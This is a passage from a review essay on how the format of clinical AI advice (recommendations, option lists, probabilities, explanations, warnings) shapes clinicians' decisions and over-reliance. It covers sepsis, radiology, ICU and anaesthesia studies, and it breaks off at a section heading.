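The emergency physician's remark suggests that a recommendation can improve a decision even if the clinician doesn't follow it. A larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians decided how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

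All the advice came from one model. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar records of past patients, groups them by the treatment given, and calculates the share of patients who died in hospital under each treatment. One group of physicians saw the treatment with the lowest death rate as a single recommendation. Another saw the two or three treatments with the lowest rates as options to consider, and a third saw the one to three treatments with the highest rates as options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had rated all 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing the model's output, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

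Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when given a single recommendation, 47.9% when given options to consider, 42.9% when given options to avoid, and 47.1% without advice. Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 1.39 to 3.12), so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation was better than no advice or options to consider. It also does not support Sivaraman and colleagues' expectation that a less directive output is safer when the model is unreliable.

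The model was unreliable in these cases, and always following its recommendation would have been right only 31.8% of the time. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, up from 8.0% without advice. This increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, which looks like over-reliance. Choosing a treatment one step away from the recommendation, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressors, seems to have protected many of them from the model's errors. When the recommendation was poor, these neighbouring choices were optimal far more often than choices further away, and their share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this rise was not statistically significant.

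The other two groups did less of this repair work. Physicians given options to consider picked a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6%, and showed no sign of being able to tell good lists from bad ones. When the options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those shown options to avoid said they would rather be told what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation was simple enough to leave physicians more attention for the patient.

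That explanation is plausible, but the physicians' repairs of poor recommendations depended on the six cases in the experiment. A physician can easily improve a poor recommendation if the best treatment is one step away from it. If the best treatment had been at the opposite corner of the range, moving part of the way towards the advice would have made the decision worse. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the result may not apply to routine sepsis. All three groups saw named treatments rather than death rates alone, so the experiment compares a single recommendation with two kinds of list, not with a probability.

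It does show that counting exact matches can miss much of a tool's influence. A physician who takes the recommended fluids but not the recommended vasopressors has relied on the software, though a log would probably record the advice as rejected. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, 25 physicians thought aloud while using eight kinds of AI information on sepsis cases. Some information led them to consider alternatives and some helped them resolve contradictions in the case, neither of which is the same as accepting or rejecting advice.

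### Estimates that change beliefs but not decisions

A probability can improve a decision only if it changes what the clinician believes and the new belief changes what she does. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They gave 51 American oncologists vignettes of three patients with advanced lung cancer, whose prognoses were good, intermediate and poor. For each patient, the oncologists estimated survival in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning (what treatment the patient would want later on). They then saw the same patient again with a prediction from an invented algorithm and answered the same questions.

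The prediction gave a range of months ("18 to 24 months"), a comparison with the oncologist's other patients ("an intermediate prognosis"), or both. The researchers counted an oncologist's estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of the figure from an established prognostic index, which they had adjusted for newer treatments. Accuracy was 54.9% before oncologists saw the prediction. It rose to 82.3% with the range and 88.2% with both, but only to 56.8% with the comparison alone, which still requires an oncologist to know the average survival in her practice.

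Oncologists changed only 1.3% of their answers on care planning and 0.7% on palliative care, or about two and one of the 153 answers to each question. One possible reason is that they already recommended care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%, which left little room for change. For the patient with the poor prognosis, these rates were 98.0% and 94.1%, so a prediction could hardly have raised them. But high baseline rates explain only part of the result, because only 43.1% recommended palliative care for the patient with the good prognosis, and the other 29 of the 51 oncologists could have switched to recommending it.

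The rest may have to do with what the prediction implied. Guidelines support early palliative care for all three patients, however long they are likely to live. The oncologists evidently disagreed, because they referred patients with poor prognoses far more often. Referrals therefore had the most room to rise among patients with good prognoses, but an oncologist who reasons this way would see no reason to refer a patient now if she will probably live for 30 to 40 months. The oncologists had also answered the same question moments earlier, and may not have wanted to contradict themselves.

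None of the three forms recommended an action. A recommendation such as "refer to palliative care" could well have changed more answers, but Parikh and colleagues did not test one.

Clinicians who agree that a patient is at high risk may still not take the action a prediction rule's designers intended. Nurek, Hay and Kostopoulou (2023), in *Comparing GPs' antibiotic prescribing decisions to a clinical prediction rule*, asked 188 British general practitioners (GPs) to judge vignettes of children with a cough. They showed the GPs no advice, but built the vignettes from the seven factors in a rule that supports antibiotics only for children at high risk of needing hospital care. One factor, recession (the skin between or below the ribs drawing in as the child breathes), raised GPs' estimates of risk more than any other, but roughly halved the odds that they would prescribe an antibiotic immediately.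 For high-risk children, the GPs most often chose a hospital assessment. A display reading "high risk" might therefore have led these GPs to send more children to hospital, although the rule was meant to guide antibiotic prescribing.

### Formats for a test result

An older trial did find that how a probability is presented can change treatment. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015) invented a disease, "Green syndrome", so that doctors couldn't rely on habits or guidelines. The 874 doctors, most of them British, read about a patient who had a 50% chance of having the disease and then had a positive blood test. The test detects 60% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and is correctly negative in 90% of people who don't (its specificity).

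Of 1,000 such patients, 500 would have the disease, and 300 of those would test positive. Of the 500 without it, 50 would test positive. So 300 of the 350 patients with positive tests would have the disease, which makes the right answer 86%. One group of doctors got a diagram that breaks patients down this way, called a natural frequency tree, and 35.3% of them gave the right probability, compared with 11.8% with a text summary of the test's accuracy. The figure was 25.8% with a nomogram, on which the doctor draws a line across three scales, and 39.9% with a graph that converts the probability before the test into the probability after it.

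Doctors also chose treatment more often with the graph (65.1%) or the tree (64.3%) than with the text (55.7%). The odds ratio was 1.49 (1.02 to 2.16) for the graph and 1.43 (0.98 to 2.08) for the tree, though the result for the tree narrowly missed statistical significance. When Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for the probability each doctor had estimated, the effect of the graph disappeared and the odds ratio for the tree fell to 1.28. This fits the idea that the formats changed treatment decisions by changing doctors' probability estimates.

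Better estimates affected treatment here, but not in the lung cancer vignettes, because the doctors had no established practice for an invented disease and had not committed to an answer before seeing the test's accuracy. Their decision also depended heavily on the probability of disease. Those who chose to treat put it at 81% on average, and those who chose neither treatment nor a biopsy put it at 54%. An assistive output is probably most useful when clinicians have no settled plan and the right action depends on how likely the disease is. About 60% of doctors given the best format still got the probability wrong, which is a good reason for software to do the calculation.

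### Vague advice and language models

Recommendations can also differ in how specific their instructions are. "Order a nerve test where clinically appropriate" leaves the clinician to decide which patients qualify, whereas "order a nerve test if leg weakness has lasted four weeks" does not (both wordings are invented). In ordinary practice, doctors seem to follow vague guideline recommendations less often than clear ones, but they may be responding to weak evidence rather than vague wording, since guideline writers may be vague mainly where the evidence is weak. A randomised comparison can separate these explanations. Shekelle, Kravitz and colleagues (2000), in *Are nonspecific practice guidelines potentially harmful?*, designed one around tests of nerve and muscle function for low back pain, using 12 vignettes and a national random sample of 900 American physicians.

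The word "consider" raises a similar problem. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, point out that no wording for the strength of evidence is generally accepted. One physician may read "consider a vasopressor" as a polite instruction and another as a passing suggestion, so designers can't be sure how directive the phrase is until they test it on its intended readers.

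Language models make such choices of wording more common, because the same model can produce a single diagnosis, a list of possibilities or a long argument. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered radiology experiment that compared these formats. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive no advice (24 physicians), a standard answer (24), a differential diagnosis, which lists several possible conditions (30), or an answer with step-by-step reasoning (23). The sepsis experiment similarly compared one recommendation with several options, but for treatment rather than diagnosis.

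Clinicians' ratings of these formats are a poor substitute for such experiments. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians rated a chart of a patient's changing risk at 83 out of 100 and a language model's written recommendations at 78. One obstetric clinician preferred explicit percentages at particular points in the pregnancy. A five-point gap among 16 people is small. The physicians in the sepsis experiment who disliked the options to avoid were right that the format served them badly, but clinicians' preferences may not usually match their performance.

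### What written cases can show

Vignettes are well suited to testing whether the form of an output can change a decision. Researchers can vary one feature at a time and estimate how much weight clinicians give it, an approach that Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008), in *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, trace to mathematical psychology. Researchers can also have experts agree on the best treatment in advance, and plant errors that would be unethical with real patients. *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?* cites earlier research in which vignettes approximated real consultations almost as well as trained actors playing patients did, and better than summaries of medical charts.

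The size of an effect is less likely to carry over to practice. Oncologists in the lung cancer experiment recommended palliative care and care planning more often than oncologists are known to in practice, perhaps because they knew researchers were watching. A recommendation may be the most noticeable thing in a vignette, but on a ward clinicians must also attend to other alerts, colleagues and the patient. Clinicians in the crisis-call, trauma, sepsis and lung cancer experiments saw at most twelve cases. After several hundred, they might have learned which recommendations to distrust, or stopped checking them.

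Researchers also decide in advance what information clinicians will have that the software lacks. In the crisis-call experiment, participants were given the same text as GPT-2, so they had no extra facts with which to correct it. The sepsis vignettes gave physicians findings from physical examinations and scans that were not among the model's inputs. In a real operating theatre or intensive care unit, clinicians have to look for such findings themselves. A directive output could do its main harm by making them less likely to look, and an experiment that supplies the findings can't detect that harm.

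## Experiments in which the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know which advice is wrong, so they usually insert the errors themselves. The fullest design compares clinicians' accuracy with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. In a hypothetical example, doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly without software, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Without the unaided group, researchers would see only the 25-point gap between correct and wrong advice. That gap overstates the harm, because 15 of those points are the benefit of correct advice, which even a doctor who ignores wrong advice goes without.

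Clinicians can also make the same mistake as the software without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software listed possible diagnoses with brief reasons and updated the list during each conversation, but the doctor could see it in only some of the consultations. The errors were the software's own, not planted by the researchers. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the list and 38.8% of the time if not. More than two-thirds of what looks like over-reliance may therefore have been the doctors' own error. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence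 interval 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, the list seems to have helped, since doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested a very directive output. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor. A screen then showed an exact recommended dose of each.

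The researchers had invented these six recommendations. Four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. After seeing the screen, the doctors could change their doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

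Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about 13 of 76, and also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The 92% reported in the abstract also counts unsafe recommendations that doctors did not stop but asked for senior help with. Requests for help rose from 40% before doctors saw any recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one, and did not change significantly after a safe one. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%), which suggests that a hospital using such a tool at night should make sure junior doctors have someone to ask.

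A doctor can also reject an unsafe dose and still move towards it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the change in the doctor's dose divided by the distance between the first dose and the recommended one. If a doctor starts at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and ends at 0.18, the influence is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%. Unsafe recommendations did not have significantly less influence than safe ones. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The doctors who shifted most also tended to ask for help, so a senior colleague might have caught many of these changes.

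Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the software's screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 700 when it was safe. They did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often. Perhaps they saw no need to, because they had examined the patient a few minutes earlier, before a recommendation could discourage them from doing so.

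In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe dose. That is too few to estimate how often this happens, but pressure from a nurse is a route to over-reliance that written cases miss.

### Wrong readings of chest X-rays and mammograms

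Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately introduced a consistent bias instead of occasional extreme errors. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In six cases, they also saw a model's predictions for these diagnoses. The output was assistive and included no advice on treatment.

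Clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time without software, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

Clinicians would be better off without a model that behaved like the biased one for more than about 20% of patients and like the standard one for the rest, assuming they reacted to each prediction as they did in the experiment. A smaller share could still be unacceptable, because a biased model repeatedly makes errors on the same kind of patient.

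The result also limits how much designers can expect to gain by leaving out the instruction. In the crisis-call experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians followed biased flags less than biased recommendations, but here a biased description alone misled clinicians. A named diagnosis probably leaves less room for judgement than a flag, since a clinician who accepts "pneumonia" has more or less decided on antibiotics.

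Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how far the radiologists fell below their unaided accuracy.

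The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice much better than these radiologists did, even though exact doses are more directive than a rating. The difference probably has more to do with the kind of error than with directiveness. An extreme overdose contradicts what any intensive care doctor knows, whereas a mammogram rating one category too low may look reasonable.

### Wrong answers from language models

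Language models can give a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument for it, so some hospitals might hope to protect their doctors by training them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes the recommendations as differential diagnoses. Half of the doctors got the model's unaltered output, and the other half got output with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

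The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors; after adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

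These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Some of that loss is help that the doctors with faulty advice did not get, and the trial had no group working without the model, so it is unclear how much was over-reliance. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

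*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* studied errors that GPT-4 made by itself. Each of 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, and those who received advice saw it in one of three formats. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy.

| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists followed it when it was wrong | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice |
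|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The list is the least directive of the three formats, but radiologists followed its wrong answers most often. The researchers suggest that radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities because a list of five looks complete. The result resembles that of the sepsis experiment in which physicians given options to consider could not tell good lists from bad ones.

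The comparison is slightly unfair to the list format because GPT-4 erred on partly different cases in each format. It put the wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases with the list, but gave a wrong answer in only four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have made some of the same seven errors unaided. Still, the gap between roughly 30% and 63–80% is large, and designers should not assume that several options are safer than one.

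### Explanations

The usual proposal for preventing over-reliance is to explain the output, so that clinicians can see when the software has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning about half of their clinicians to see which parts of the X-ray the model had used. When the model was biased, these explanations were meant to reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Biased predictions still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them. The standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 points without them.

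Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice that the model was basing its prediction on the wrong part of the image. They may not have known how to interpret a highlighted area of bone, or they may have paid attention only to the prediction. Better training in reading such images might help, though clinicians would then have to check every image while on duty.

Similar explanations seem to add little even without a deliberately introduced bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when an image also showed what had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

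Results in favour of explanations are hard to interpret when all the advice in a study is correct, as it was in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Under those conditions, an explanation that merely made clinicians more willing to agree would also raise their accuracy, but the same explanation could be harmful when the advice is wrong.

There is better evidence for the step-by-step reasoning in the radiology experiment, because GPT-4's errors were real and radiologists shown this format were the most accurate. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes. Their figures give little support for that, since radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with a single diagnosis and a wrong explanation (30.6%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format's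 advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct, but disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where the format could matter most. Written reasoning may well be more useful than a highlighted image, because a radiologist can check a claim such as "the lesion has a smooth edge" against the scan, but the experiment does not establish that it prevents over-reliance.

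Festor and colleagues showed doctors four explanations beside each recommendation, including the patient data that influenced it most and the predicted change in the risk of death. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that the average number of fixations on these explanations rose from 75 to 94 when the dose was unsafe. The increase was not significant, but with 19 doctors the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They also found no relation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. A hospital that uses a satisfaction survey to choose an explanation could therefore choose one that doctors rarely look at.

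### Stated uncertainty

A probability such as 77% expresses uncertainty about the patient, but it doesn't show that the software may have made a mistake. A separate warning could alert clinicians to the doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors who had received AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

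Half of the doctors also saw two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other gave an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best evidence here that a change to the display can reduce the damage from wrong advice, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The two warnings appeared together, so either could have produced the benefit. The traffic light seems more likely, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and gives a doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

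The main objection is that the traffic light is itself advice and can be wrong. Other language models may easily spot a planted error, because none of them would have made it. But when a case leads ChatGPT to a real error, it may lead the three models that check the answer to the same error. The doctor then sees a wrong diagnosis with a green light, which could do more harm than no light. Researchers could test this by collecting errors that a model makes on its own and checking how many get a red rating.

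### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the output until clinicians have recorded a decision, so that they look at the patient first and have their own answer to compare with the advice. Doctors in the simulated ward worked this way and stopped most of the unsafe doses. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians who had already chosen the right answer rarely switched to a wrong recommendation.

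Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the order may not explain the results. The errors in the simulated ward were extreme, and the trauma clinicians seldom switched to correct recommendations either. The main objection to having clinicians decide first is that people tend to defend an answer they have committed to, so this remedy may replace over-reliance with under-reliance. The radiology researchers cite work on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards.

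Doctors who decide first can still make use of advice. Those in the simulated ward changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation. Whether deciding first is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong and how serious its errors are. It seems sensible for a vasopressor dose, where a wrong figure could kill the patient, but less so for a list of rare diagnoses, which is meant to suggest something the doctor has not thought of. Recording a decision also takes time, and a hurried doctor might enter anything to see the output.

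### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Planted errors are far more frequent in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate, affecting half of the cases in the language-model trials and a third in the simulated ward. The average drop in scores therefore overstates the harm that a more reliable tool would do. At the rough estimate of 28 points lost per faulty case, a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points compared with a perfect one.

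But the loss in each faulty case could be larger in practice. Doctors learn to check the advice when it is wrong in every second case, but they may have stopped checking after 50 good recommendations in a row. If the loss per error doubled, the average would still fall by only 2.8 points, though the loss would be much larger for the patients whose doctors received wrong advice. Researchers try to build some trust in advance, as Dratsch and colleagues did with ten correct suggestions, but a session of about an hour can't reproduce months of use.

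The type of error also matters. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. Moderate errors are harder to spot, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. The doctors in the simulated ward also had no time limit and had to say whether they would stop each recommendation, which nobody asks doctors to do on a busy unit.

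Other features of the experiments tend to exaggerate over-reliance. A doctor with a written case can't order another test, wait an hour to see whether the patient improves or talk to the family, any of which could expose wrong advice, and no patient suffers if she is careless. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real care in which some specialists received a language model's report on the patient before the consultation. The researchers could not tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without a report, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not rule out over-reliance on the occasional wrong report, because a few bad decisions among many ordinary ones would hardly change the notes as a whole.

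## Trials in patient care with and without a recommendation

Hospital trials, unlike experiments with written cases, let researchers follow what happens to patients. Most compare one form of decision support with usual care. The two Utrecht studies come closest to comparing two forms, because the same department used the same nausea model, first with a percentage alone and later with a recommendation added.

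### A percentage without a recommendation

Between March 2006 and December 2007, Kappen and colleagues ran a trial with 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients having planned surgery. Anaesthetists in one group saw each patient's predicted risk on the screen throughout the operation, and the others worked as usual. The main outcome was whether the patient felt sick, vomited or needed an antiemetic in the first 24 hours after surgery.

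The researchers randomised anaesthetists rather than patients, a design called cluster randomisation. An anaesthetist who has often seen "62%" beside women having abdominal surgery may start treating similar women differently even when the screen shows no figure. If each anaesthetist had treated some patients with the percentage and some without, this learning would have changed the care of both groups and made the effect look smaller. Randomising anaesthetists reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because colleagues talk to each other. The researchers therefore asked those who saw the percentages not to discuss nausea with those who didn't.

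The drawback is that patients of the same anaesthetist tend to get similar treatment, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, give the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Here m is the average number of patients per anaesthetist, and the ICC (intraclass correlation coefficient) measures how alike the outcomes of one anaesthetist's patients are. The Utrecht researchers calculated that they would need 295 patients per group if patients' outcomes were independent. They assumed 175 patients per anaesthetist and an ICC of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 18.4 and raises the requirement to about 5,430 per group. The ICC turned out to be only 0.02, so the trial was more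 informative than planned.

Randomising only a few dozen anaesthetists also makes chance differences between the groups more likely. In the percentage group, 38% of patients went home the same day, compared with 27% in the usual-care group. The analysis excluded anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients, leaving 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

### How treatment changed with risk

A useful percentage should lead to more treatment for some patients and less for others, and an average over all patients can hide both changes. The researchers therefore let the effect of seeing the percentages vary with predicted risk. In simplified form, their analysis of treatment was

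log(expected number of treatments) = a + b × group + c × risk + d × group × risk,

where "group" is 1 for anaesthetists who saw the percentages and 0 for the others. If d is zero, seeing the percentages multiplies treatment by the same factor at every level of risk. If d is positive, the factor grows with risk. The full model also allowed for differences between individual anaesthetists and for changes over time.

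The estimate of d, converted to a ratio, was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.0), so anaesthetists who saw the percentages matched treatment to risk more closely. The table shows this for some of the trial's ten equal-sized bands of patients. The average numbers of treatments come from the trial's published percentages of patients who received none, one, two, three or four. The treatments were ondansetron, droperidol, dexamethasone and propofol in place of an inhaled anaesthetic.

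| Predicted risk | Treatments per patient, usual care | Treatments per patient, percentage shown | Patients sick, usual care | Patients sick, percentage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 25–30% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 26% | 28% |
| 42–47% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 44% | 44% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

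Showing the probability without a recommendation clearly changed how much treatment anaesthetists gave. Patients in the highest probability band got about 50% more treatment than similar patients under usual care, and those in the lowest band got slightly less. If the percentage had worked only as a reminder, treatment should have risen in every band, so anaesthetists seem more likely to have relied on the figure itself.

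However, the researchers also taught the percentage group, over several sessions, how the model worked and how effective each drug was. After a year, they emailed each anaesthetist the rate of nausea among their own patients. They did not tell the anaesthetists how many drugs to give at a particular risk. A hospital that showed the percentage without the teaching and feedback might see a smaller change.

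The trial's main figure for treatment is a rate ratio of 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4), which suggests that treatment doubled, but the table shows a rise of only about 14% over all patients. Part of the reason is that b, in a formula like the one above, gives the ratio at one reference level of risk, not the average over all patients. Propofol probably also contributes to the difference, because it counted as a treatment and 48% of the usual-care patients received it, compared with 39% in the percentage group. Without propofol, the number of drugs per patient doubles, from about 0.18 under usual care to 0.36 with the percentage. The percentage appeared after the case had begun, so it had little chance to influence the choice of anaesthetic. The gap in propofol use more likely reflects which anaesthetists happened to be in each group.

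### Why patients were no better off

Overall, 41% of patients in the percentage group were sick, compared with 43% under usual care (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.10). Given the 43% rate under usual care, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 40% to 45% in the percentage group, so the trial could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that each antiemetic prevents a quarter of episodes and that sickness would fall by ten percentage points. If each antiemetic does prevent a quarter of episodes, the extra treatment that patients actually received (0.09 treatments per patient if propofol counts, 0.18 if it doesn't) should have lowered the overall rate by only about one or two points. Kappen and colleagues now advise researchers to calculate before starting a trial whether a plausible change in treatment could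 make enough difference to patients.

In the highest band, half a treatment more per patient should have cut the rate by about eight points, but it fell by only one. Chance could account for much of the shortfall, since fewer than 900 patients in that band had complete follow-up. The drugs may also have worked less well than in earlier trials, many of which enrolled only patients at particularly high risk, such as women having keyhole surgery. Or the model may have directed some of the extra drugs to people who didn't need them, because it had only a modest ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. The researchers could not separate these explanations because the trial tested the model, the anaesthetists' decisions and the drugs together.

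Anaesthetists also remained cautious about adding treatments for high-risk patients. Among patients in the highest risk band whose anaesthetists saw the percentage, only about 10% received three or four treatments and 12% received none, although more than two may be appropriate for such patients. An anaesthetist who sees "70%" may well agree that the patient needs more than usual but add one drug when a guideline would have recommended adding two.

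### The same model with a recommendation

The disappointing result led the Utrecht group to try a more directive output, which kept the percentage and added a recommendation drawn largely from international guidelines. Kappen and colleagues studied 1,483 inpatients who had planned surgery, this time without randomisation, comparing a period of usual care with a later period in which anaesthetists saw the recommendations.

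Anaesthetists gave 0.5 more antiemetics (0.4 to 0.6) to each patient the software identified as at greater risk. Nausea and vomiting became less common, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. If 43% of patients would otherwise be sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a fall to about 31%.

A rough calculation from the two studies' intervals suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between their odds ratios, 0.97 and 0.60. The studies differed less in how much treatment was added. Showing the percentage alone also added about 0.5 treatments per patient in the highest risk band, but only 0.3 in the band below and roughly 0.3 on average across the top three. The recommendation therefore seems to have added more drugs over a wider range of patients, though "greater risk" may not mean the same patients in both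 studies.

The benefit also looks too large for the extra drugs to explain. If 60% of high-risk patients would be sick under usual care, an average of half a drug more per patient should reduce that to about 52%, assuming each drug prevents a quarter of episodes. An odds ratio of 0.45 would reduce it to 40%. The extra drugs could explain the whole result if the true odds ratio was 0.72, the cautious end of the interval, which also gives 52%. If it was nearer the middle of the interval, something else must have improved as well, such as the timing of the drugs, the choice between them or care unrelated to the software.

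### Other explanations for the difference

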